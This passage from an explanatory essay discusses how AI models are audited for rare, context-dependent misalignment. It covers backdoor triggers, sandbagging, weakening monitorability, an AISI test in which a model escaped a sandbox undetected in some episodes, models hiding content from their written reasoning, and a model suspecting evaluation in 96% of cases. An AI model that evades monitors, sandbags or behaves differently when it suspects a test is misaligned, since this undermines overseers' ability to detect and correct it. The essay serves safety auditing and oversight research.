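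That is the closest any of these trials came to recovering an unknown trigger, and it resembles the searches for memorized training examples described earlier. This trigger was probably easier to find than the coding assistant's, because half of the 6,000 training examples for the model trained on conversations demonstrated the behavior, and an auditor might think to imitate "a researcher at Anthropic" anyway.

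AuditBench also cannot measure false accusations, because every model in it has a planted behavior. In the sandbagging game, the blue team's first verdict was wrong about all three benign models.

### What audits of real models can establish

With a commercial model, nobody knows in advance what an audit should find, so auditors have to argue from incomplete evidence. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* distinguishes "pervasive" misalignment from "context-dependent" misalignment, which appears only in some circumstances. The company argues that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to exist undiscovered, partly because its alignment assessment would probably have found it.

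For context-dependent misalignment, Anthropic argues instead that the expected harm is low and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. Dividing the argument this way is sensible because a finite set of tests is much better evidence against common behavior than against rare behavior. But the safeguards then have to work on behavior nobody has seen. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

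In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for catastrophic risks, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because the safeguards or alignment training were strong. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

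The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Its conclusion still matters for rare behavior, because a safety argument that rests mainly on a model's inability to do enough damage weakens as models become more capable, even if the audits stay just as good.

Monitoring may also be getting harder. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews in *Loss of Oversight* to assess how audits, monitoring and incident investigations might become less effective. In December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) followed up with results from its own tests of frontier models. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues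 add that some are weakening faster than they anticipated.

One such property is that models write out their reasoning, where a monitor can read it. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of AISI's figures. Without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Methods that use activations become more valuable when a text-only monitor can't examine unwritten reasoning, but this doesn't make them more reliable.

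AISI also tested models in a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what a model can access. The monitor saw the models' actions but not their reasoning. With the weakest protections, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of test episodes, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of all episodes. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly every case that required the most complex actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

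The most worrying result for rare behavior may be how often a model suspects it is being tested. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If a model misbehaves only when it sees no sign of a test, the inputs that trigger the misbehavior could make up most of its real use and still be nearly absent from the audit. At that rate, an audit of 2,100 transcripts would contain only about 84 in which the model had not raised the possibility of a test, and it might have suspected one in some of those too. The 96% figure makes good behavior in tests weaker evidence about real use, though it doesn't show that the model behaves differently when it is suspicious.

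### What interpretability can add

Neel Nanda, who coauthored the earlier studies by Smith and colleagues and by Wong and colleagues, argues that interpretability cannot make an audit highly reliable but is useful as one layer among several. Every explanation leaves something out, and nobody can show that the missing part is harmless. But behavioral tests also have weaknesses, including that models can recognize them, and a probe might catch some of what those tests miss.

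This argument depends on the methods failing in different cases, and the trials give mixed support for that. Reading transcripts and varying prompts misled the team about Cedar, while the probes were right. But in AuditBench, the internal tools helped least on the models that were hardest to audit by chat.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argues that evidence of misalignment has to lead to behavior that people can check. A company is unlikely to withdraw a valuable model because of a probe reading that its own experts can't agree on, and outsiders have even less reason to trust one. A prompt that reliably makes the model write flawed code is much more convincing. On this view, interpretability is most useful for helping auditors decide where to look.

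The sandbagging game supports Redwood's point about persuasion, because the blue team had correct evidence from the probes and didn't act on it. The team changed its mind because Cedar's test scores rose. But Redwood's standard is hardest to meet when the behavior is rare. If nobody can find the coding assistant's trigger, there is no bad behavior to show anyone until a customer happens to set it off.

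Suppose a comparison of the assistant's weights reveals a suspicious change, but the auditors can't make the assistant write flawed code. Redwood's standard is a good reason to keep looking and not to announce that the assistant has a backdoor. Nanda's position supports using the clue anyway, for example by running more security tests on the assistant's code. The auditors can do both, which seems better than clearing the assistant just because nobody has reproduced the flaw.

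Only ARC's approach could, in principle, replace the millions of tests that sampling requires, because formal explanations could cover untested inputs. But its methods don't yet work on trained language models.

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved closer to Nanda's position. In December 2026, it shifted its focus from fully explaining neural networks to safety work that can be useful within 18 months. Jack Lindsey wrote in the team's announcement that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proven difficult, while translating internal activity into text was proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production, but the team says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defense.

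### What an audit report would have to state

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) doubts that outside auditors can verify much yet. She argues that AI companies don't make standardized safety claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. But some useful claims about rare behavior are easy to standardize.

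The most basic is how many inputs the auditors tested, where those inputs came from, and what failure rate the results rule out. If the auditors find no flaws in 2,100 independent requests, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about one in 700 for requests of that kind. If the requests come from only 700 starting instructions and those from the same instruction are nearly identical, the limit is closer to one in 230. It also depends on whether the auditors would notice a flaw. If they recognize a fraction r of the flaws they encounter, the limit becomes

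3 / (rn)

With r = 0.5 and 2,100 independent requests, that is about one in 350. A claim about one-in-a-million behavior would need another kind of evidence, which the report should identify.

If the auditors used scenarios designed to provoke bad behavior, this limit applies only to those scenarios. The report should then list the kinds of triggers they tried, such as dates, customers, tools and languages. Readers could then see which kinds were left out, although the list wouldn't give them a probability.

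For any average score or explanation fidelity score, the report should also give the worst individual results, how many transcripts people read, and how they chose them.

Auditors should test their procedure on planted behaviors and report how rare each one was among the audit's inputs. One test would plant the same security flaw in three copies of the coding assistant, with triggers that appear in one request in 100, one in 10,000 and one in a million. If the audit finds only the most common one, its coverage ends roughly between one in 100 and one in 10,000. None of the four trials varied rarity in this way. The test should also include benign models, and the report should separate blind results from anything the auditors found after learning the answers.

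The report should state whether the auditors tested the exact model the developer will release, and whether they had its weights, earlier checkpoints and training data. It should also state how often the model appeared to suspect it was being tested, and which detectors' scores the developer used in training.

If the safety case depends on catching rare behavior after release, the report should also cover the monitor. Besides its AUROC, readers need to know what share of live requests it checks, its recall and false-alarm rate at the threshold in use, and how many alarms people can investigate each day.

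Readers need to know what evidence is missing and who decided to leave it out. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the October review, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that it made no redactions and that their conclusions did not change during Anthropic's prepublication review. In November, METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A report on an audit for rare behavior could likewise list any triggers, test results or monitoring failures that the auditors saw but could not describe.
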